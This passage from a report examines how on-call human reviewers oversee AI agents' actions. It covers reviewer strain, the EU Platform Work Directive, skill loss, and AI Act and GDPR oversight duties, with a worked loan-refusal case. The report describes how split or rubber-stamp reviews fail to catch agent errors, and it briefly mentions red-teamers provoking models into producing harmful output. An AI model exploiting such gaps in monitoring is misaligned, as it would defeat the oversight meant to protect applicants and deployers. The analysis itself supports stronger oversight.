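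The survey took place at a single point in time, so tired people may have found the uncertainty harder to bear. Most of these employees also received at most one call in a typical duty, so their experience is closer to that of someone on call overnight for a rare emergency than to that of the company's daytime reviewers, who get about nine cases an hour. *Are Individuals with Low Trait Anxiety Better Suited to On-Call Work?* describes research linking the mere possibility of a call to anxiety, which may explain why on-call workers sleep badly even on quiet nights. *Understanding the Differing Impacts of On-Call Work for Males and Females* reviews earlier research and mentions workers who always felt "on edge".

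The company should give its night reviewers a shift with a fixed end rather than ask daytime staff to leave alerts on while they sleep.

The closest comparison for repetitive decisions is the work of content moderators, who decide whether posts break a website's rules. They often have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and may make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025). The company's reviewers would judge about 74 cases in eight hours. If a provider met the same speed target with seven people and two-minute reviews, each person would judge 137 cases and have half as long for each one.

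Moderators also see material that most payment reviewers never will. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. Those who saw distressing content every day scored 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it less than monthly scored about the same as the weekly and monthly group. The survey didn't compare moderators with different speed targets, so it can't separate the effect of hurrying from that of the content.

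An agent that answers abuse reports might upset its reviewers, though one that approves invoices rarely will. People who test AI models for weaknesses by provoking them into producing harmful material have already complained of the strain. *When Testing AI Tests Us* reports that four of these testers, from Meta, asked attendees to "be kind to your red teams!" at a hacker convention in 2024.

### Which protections researchers have tested

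Facebook lets its moderators blur disturbing pictures or remove their colour. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these changes protect viewers. It randomly assigned 309 online participants to judge 32 images, most of them unpleasant, in their original form, blurred or in grey. All three groups became similarly anxious and had similar numbers of unwanted memories of the images. In a second study, 365 people chose their own format; 70% picked the originals, and those who chose a modified version fared no better.

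Few of the participants had ever moderated content, and the task was short. An earlier trial cited by Lewitzka and colleagues used real moderators for two weeks at a time. Grey images improved their positive mood, while blurred images frustrated them and lowered it. Neither changed their negative mood. The moderators had seen the unmodified images first, so they may have expected the modified ones to help.

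Training has a slightly better record, though the evidence is weak. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs who could use paid working time to attend sessions on coping with stress. Secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50, and burnout rose slightly.

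The study had no comparison group, and all the researchers worked for TaskUs. Only 131 moderators reached the last survey, and they had started with slightly lower stress and burnout than the group as a whole. If struggling moderators left, the average could have stayed level while individuals got worse.

In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their employer's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but their general distress was no lower. Those who worried about confidentiality did worse on every measure. A reviewer who thinks a counsellor reports to the shift manager may not say much, so the company should use an outside service that shares nothing about individuals.

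Rotation and shorter shifts are harder to judge. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue, but they don't report a trial of either, and Savio and colleagues don't mention one in their summary of earlier interventions for moderators. The difference between daily and weekly exposure gives some reason to spread upsetting cases across the team. If one case a day is disturbing, 13 reviewers taking turns would each see one about every two weeks. But this would also expose more people to upsetting cases, and the company should let reviewers opt out.

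The company could test shift length itself. It already plants bad actions throughout the day, so it could randomly assign some weeks to six-hour shifts and others to eight, then compare catch rates and how tired reviewers feel.

### Offshore and flexible pools

Reviewers in other time zones can cover the company's nights during their own daytime, which avoids much of the harm that night work does to sleep. They may also cost less. If reviewers abroad earned $5 an hour instead of $20, keeping 13 on duty around the clock would cost $46,800 a month instead of $187,200. The company could then afford to pay reviewers for the time they spend waiting and keep more of them on call than it needs.

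The job can also be better than the alternatives. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, 89 of the moderators had moved from customer support, and half of those said the change had improved their wellbeing. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes data workers who campaigned and went to court after losing their jobs. They wanted better conditions and recognition of their qualifications and their part in building AI systems, but didn't object to the work itself.

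Flexible hours attract many people to crowd work, but *CrowdWorkSheets* points out that competition for tasks can push workers to be constantly available, which takes away much of that flexibility. A pool that pays per review has the same problem, because reviewers may choose their own hours but their income depends on being logged in when requests arrive.

Workers in these pools also have little protection if a client suddenly leaves, as Sama's workers found when Meta cancelled its contract. On some platforms, software can end a person's work without notice. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas in which nearly a third of platform workers said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing.

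Fear of losing work can affect quality as well as income. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings. A reviewer with the same fear might approve a database command they don't understand. The company should let reviewers decline a case without penalty, and count declined cases separately from wrong verdicts.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) found that several teams had tried new pay structures, mental health support and better communication between engineers and the people who label their data. These experiments are voluntary, so a client that wants the same measures for its reviewers would have to put them in the contract. The contract could set a minimum hourly income that counts waiting time, and a notice period of, say, two months.

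### What the Platform Work Directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, makes it easier for people who find work through a platform to claim employee rights. If the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work, the law presumes that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise.

A review provider might find that difficult, because it sets a 60-second response time, assigns cases through its software, and scores reviewers with planted tests. A reviewer who logs in when they like and can refuse any case would have a weaker claim. National courts will still decide what counts as control.

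The directive has no article on pay for waiting. But employees can claim the minimum wage, and their waiting may count as working time. In 2018, the EU's top court ruled that standby at home was working time for a Belgian firefighter who had to reach the station within eight minutes. A reviewer who must respond within 60 seconds has even less freedom than the firefighter did. The court left the rate of standby pay to national law.

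Other rules protect self-employed people too, and several would affect how a review service operates:

- The provider must explain how its software assigns work and evaluates people. It would have to disclose that it uses planted tests, though probably not which cases are tests.
- Only a person may suspend a reviewer or close their account, so a low test score can't lock anyone out automatically. The reviewer must get written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and an answer to any appeal within two weeks.
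- The provider's monitoring software can't process data about emotional or psychological state, which would rule out a webcam that looks for signs of stress.
- Reviewers must have a way to talk to each other privately, and the provider can't monitor it. They could use the same channel to agree on verdicts, so the provider has to protect the independence of their votes in other ways, such as random assignment.

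The provider must also assess risks to the mental health of reviewers who count as employees, and can't use automated systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on them. A countdown clock that cuts a reviewer's pay might break that rule.

EU countries had to write all this into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Spain had introduced its own presumption of employment in 2021 and Belgium in 2023, according to the law firm Littler.

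A day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. In Germany, the upper house of parliament had asked the government for one. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports the upper house's suggestion that food-delivery platforms should have to employ their workers directly, since subcontracting can leave it unclear who is responsible for them. The directive does require equal protection for people hired through an intermediary, which matters for review services that recruit through outsourcing companies.

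Countries that continue to miss the deadline risk fines. The EU's top court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* that trade unions also worry about what the new laws will contain, and have warned that some countries plan to weaken existing protections.

The directive covers only work done inside the EU, so even full compliance would leave out much of an offshore pool. It covers a reviewer in Lisbon who works for an American platform, but not a reviewer in Nairobi who works for a German one. This could give providers another reason to hire outside the EU. The International Labour Organization has adopted a treaty on platform work that could narrow the gap, but only in countries that ratify it.

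### Keeping reviewers' skills

Good working conditions may keep reviewers in the job, but the job can cause them to lose the knowledge they need. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a task, its operators get less practice and are least prepared when they have to step in. Newcomers may be worse off because they may never learn the task properly.

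Splitting reviews could make this worse. Someone who spends six months comparing account numbers will probably become quick and accurate at it, but they get no practice at connecting one warning sign with another, and they may never find out which of their approvals were wrong. Nobody seems to have followed people who review fragments long enough to measure this loss. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from people who use AI systems in their own work.

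Whether reviewers lose their skills depends on where their expertise comes from. An accountant who reviews cases for three hours a week and keeps books the rest of the time gets plenty of practice from the bookkeeping, even if the reviews are tiny. A part-time panel may therefore keep its skills better than full-time staff who only review.

The company could use some of the waiting time it already pays its own staff for. Reviewers could audit complete tasks between requests, and later learn how their own cases turned out. They could also each spend two hours a week paying suppliers or maintaining databases by hand. With 55 full-time reviewers, that would take 110 hours a week, or about three more employees.

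To test whether this is enough, the company could give everyone a few whole cases each quarter, including some where several ordinary steps are dangerous in combination. If the people who normally see only fragments catch fewer of these over time, they should spend more of their hours on whole reviews.

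## Meeting legal requirements for human oversight

Two European laws matter most to a service that splits each review among on-call reviewers. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems used for certain sensitive purposes, and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, restricts important decisions about people that no person has meaningfully considered. Neither law mentions reviews divided among several people, so a company has to work out for itself whether their partial answers together amount to oversight.

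### Which duties apply now

The AI Act's oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems. These are either safety-related parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems intended for uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The listed uses include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that AI agents don't necessarily fall into either group. For example, an agent that decides whether a person gets a loan is high-risk, but one that pays suppliers probably isn't.

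Adding human reviewers doesn't stop an AI system from being classified as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that the European Commission regards human oversight as a requirement that high-risk systems must meet.

The oversight duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that took effect six days before that date, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It didn't change what the duties require.

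| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR limits on solely automated decisions | May 2018 |
| AI Act: support for staff's understanding of AI | February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| AI Act: human oversight of Annex III systems, such as loan decisions | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: human oversight of AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems in use before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agent may lose this exemption quickly if its developer keeps rebuilding it.

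For now, the AI Act requires little of a review service. Companies must take measures to help their staff, and others who operate AI systems on their behalf, understand AI. This probably covers contract reviewers, but companies don't have to guarantee that any reviewer reaches a particular level of understanding. National authorities have had enforcement powers since August 2026, though Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin only where countries have set up those authorities.

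### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly addresses the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name. The people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate" (European Commission, *Article 14*). Splitting the review among parallel reviewers makes some of these things much harder than others.

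Reviewers must understand what the system can and can't do well enough to spot when it malfunctions. A contractor can learn to compare account numbers in an afternoon, but that teaches them almost nothing about the agent. The service would have to train every reviewer on the whole system, even those who only see one part of a case.

Reviewers must also stay aware of automation bias. The invented company's planted tests help with this by showing how often reviewers approve something they shouldn't.

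The third ability, interpreting the system's output correctly, is the hardest to preserve when the work is split among several reviewers. A credit score combines income, debts and payment history, so a reviewer who has checked only the income can't tell whether the score makes sense.

Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and reviewers who can refuse a held action can do at least part of this. Finally, overseers must be able to stop the system safely. The invented company's reviewers can block one payment, but they have no button that stops the agent. A contractor who finds a wrong figure also can't tell whether the agent has made the same mistake in 500 other cases.

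Different people could each hold some of these abilities. Gaube and colleagues describe layers of oversight, in which some people correct single outputs as they appear while others watch the system's behaviour over days or weeks and have it redesigned or retrained. A review service could similarly let contractors refuse actions and let a supervisor who sees all the refusals stop the agent.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't require them to be employees. The deployer is free to organise its own resources, but only in how it carries out the oversight measures the provider has specified. If a loan system's instructions call for a credit officer to read the whole file, a lender that divides the file among four contractors isn't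 following those instructions.

A deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, tell people when it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and suspend a system it has reason to think endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. A review provider that learns of a problem but has no way to tell its client could leave the client in breach.

### When two people must confirm a match

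Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

This rule requires two complete checks. Two contractors who each compared half of a face wouldn't satisfy it, because neither would have verified the identification. But a service could follow its wording and still defeat its purpose by asking more people until two of them agreed. If each reviewer independently rejects 80% of false matches, 4% will get past two reviewers who must both confirm, but 10% will get past three reviewers if any two confirmations are enough. The service should therefore fix the number of reviewers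 before anyone sees the match.

### Decisions that no person has really made

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right doesn't apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

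Britain inherited this article but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, a lawyer, explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that British law has moved from generally banning solely automated decisions, with exceptions, to permitting them with safeguards. The law now defines such a decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement".

The most detailed current account of what "meaningful" requires is draft guidance that Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published for consultation in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

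- assess the decision while it can still change;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects meaningful human involvement in every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. The invented company usually saves effort by letting software clear 99.5% of actions and auditing a sample. It can do this for database lookups but not for loan refusals, because if software alone clears a refusal, nobody has been meaningfully involved in it, however many others the auditors check.

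A decision can count as solely automated even if a person clicks to confirm it. When the ICO examined automated recruitment tools, most employers believed that their managers made the decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who can see every candidate's score and answers, but mainly reviews the candidates marked green and glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. It doesn't treat decisions that way when a recruiter reads every candidate's scores, answers and CV and weighs the tool's recommendations before deciding.

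EU regulators have taken a similar position, though British guidance doesn't bind them. In 2019, the ICO summarised its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. Both expected reviewers to weigh and interpret a recommendation, and to have the authority and competence to go against it.

Courts have also considered whether a person's involvement in a decision is more than a formality. In 2023, the EU's top court ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The same year, Amsterdam's court of appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic.

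### A refused loan in four parts

Suppose a lender uses an on-call service to review its agent's decisions. Elena applies for a loan and the agent proposes to refuse it. The service splits the review into four questions and gives each to a different contractor, who sees only the documents for that question.

| Contractor's question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the income figure right? | Yes, Elena earned an average of €2,400 a month over the past year |
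| Are the debts right? | Yes, Elena repays €600 a month and missed one payment in March |
| Are the documents genuine and complete? | Yes, including a letter from Elena's employer |
| Did the agent apply the lending limit correctly? | Yes, repayments would rise to €900 a month, or 37.5% of income, and the limit is 35% |

All four contractors are right, and the refusal goes out. But the employer's letter says that Elena was on parental leave for four months of the year, at €1,200 a month, and has since returned to the usual salary of €3,000. At that salary, the repayments would take up 30% of Elena's income, which is within the limit. The missed payment also fell during the leave.

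None of the contractors saw enough information to disagree with the refusal. The first could see that Elena's pay had fallen and recovered, but not why. The third read the letter without knowing that income was the problem.

None of them could have changed the result either. A contractor who found an error could have delayed the refusal, but nobody had the authority to grant the loan or to ask whether a 12-month average was fair to someone returning from leave.

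Anyone would also find it hard to explain the refusal properly, because the lender's records show only four correct answers and a percentage. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that someone challenging an automated loan decision might need to know which data the system used, what period it covered and which risk factors it identified. Elena needs to know the period. In 2025, the EU's top court ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that an automated credit assessment actually applied to their data.

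Under the ICO's criteria, this decision looks solely automated, even though four people each checked part of the case. That wouldn't necessarily make it unlawful. In Britain, the lender could treat the decision as solely automated and provide the required safeguards. In the EU, the lender would also need to meet one of Article 22's exceptions. If Elena then objected, a person would have to reconsider the case. The ICO quotes the EDPB's view that this must be someone with "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", so another four partial checks wouldn't be enough.

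### Whether a lead reviewer is enough

The lender could add a lead reviewer who receives the four answers, can open the whole file, has the power to grant the loan and must write down the reasons for the decision. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether this would count as human oversight, or on any review assembled from partial answers. Courts have not yet applied Articles 14 and 26 because the duties haven't started.

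There is a good case that oversight divided among several reviewers meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Article 14 refers to "natural persons" in the plural, Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources, and neither requires every overseer to see everything. The two-person rule for biometric matches suggests that lawmakers asked for separate, complete checks when they wanted them. Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight may often have to be distributed among several people, if each has clearly assigned tasks and responsibilities. Banks have long made lending decisions this way, with one employee verifying documents, another assessing the risk and a third signing.

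The opposing argument is that the abilities in Article 14 belong to a person, and that four people who each understand a quarter of a case are not equivalent to one person who understands all of it. A contractor who can only answer "yes" or "no" about payslips lacks the competence and authority that Article 26 requires of people assigned to oversight. A lead who sees four approvals and signs is in much the same position as the recruitment manager glancing at red candidates. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Splitting the review also worsens the "many hands" problem described by Gardhouse and colleagues, in which responsibility for an agent is already divided among the companies that build and use it.

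The first argument seems stronger on who may take part, and the second on what at least one reviewer must be able to do. The law probably allows a lender to use contractors to check the payslips and debts. But before the refusal goes out, somebody still has to consider the whole case and really be able to reach a different answer. On that view, the version without a lead fails, while the other may pass, depending on how the lead works.

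As evidence of that, the lender should record what the lead opened, how long they spent, what they decided and why, and how often they overruled the agent. A lead who signs 60 refusals an hour has a minute for each, and will struggle to show that they considered Elena's letter. The lender could also test the lead with planted cases like Elena's, in which every part is correct but the refusal is wrong. The lead needs the original documents too. The ICO's guidance on reviewing contested decisions calls for access to all the relevant data, so a file that hides private details from reviewers may hide too much from the lead.

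The lender remains responsible for the decision under both laws. Its contract with the review provider can settle who pays for a mistake, but it can't pass the legal duty to the provider or to the lead.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) mentions future guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers. The Commission and the EDPB were also preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, according to *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act won't be binding, and only the EU's top court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

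Until then, the lender has little reason to take the risk. If four contractors work in parallel for 75 seconds each and the lead then spends two minutes on the whole file, the decision takes 195 seconds and uses seven minutes of work. One person working alone would take 240 seconds, or four minutes. Elena can wait another 45 seconds for a loan decision, so the lender would do better to have one qualified person read the whole file.
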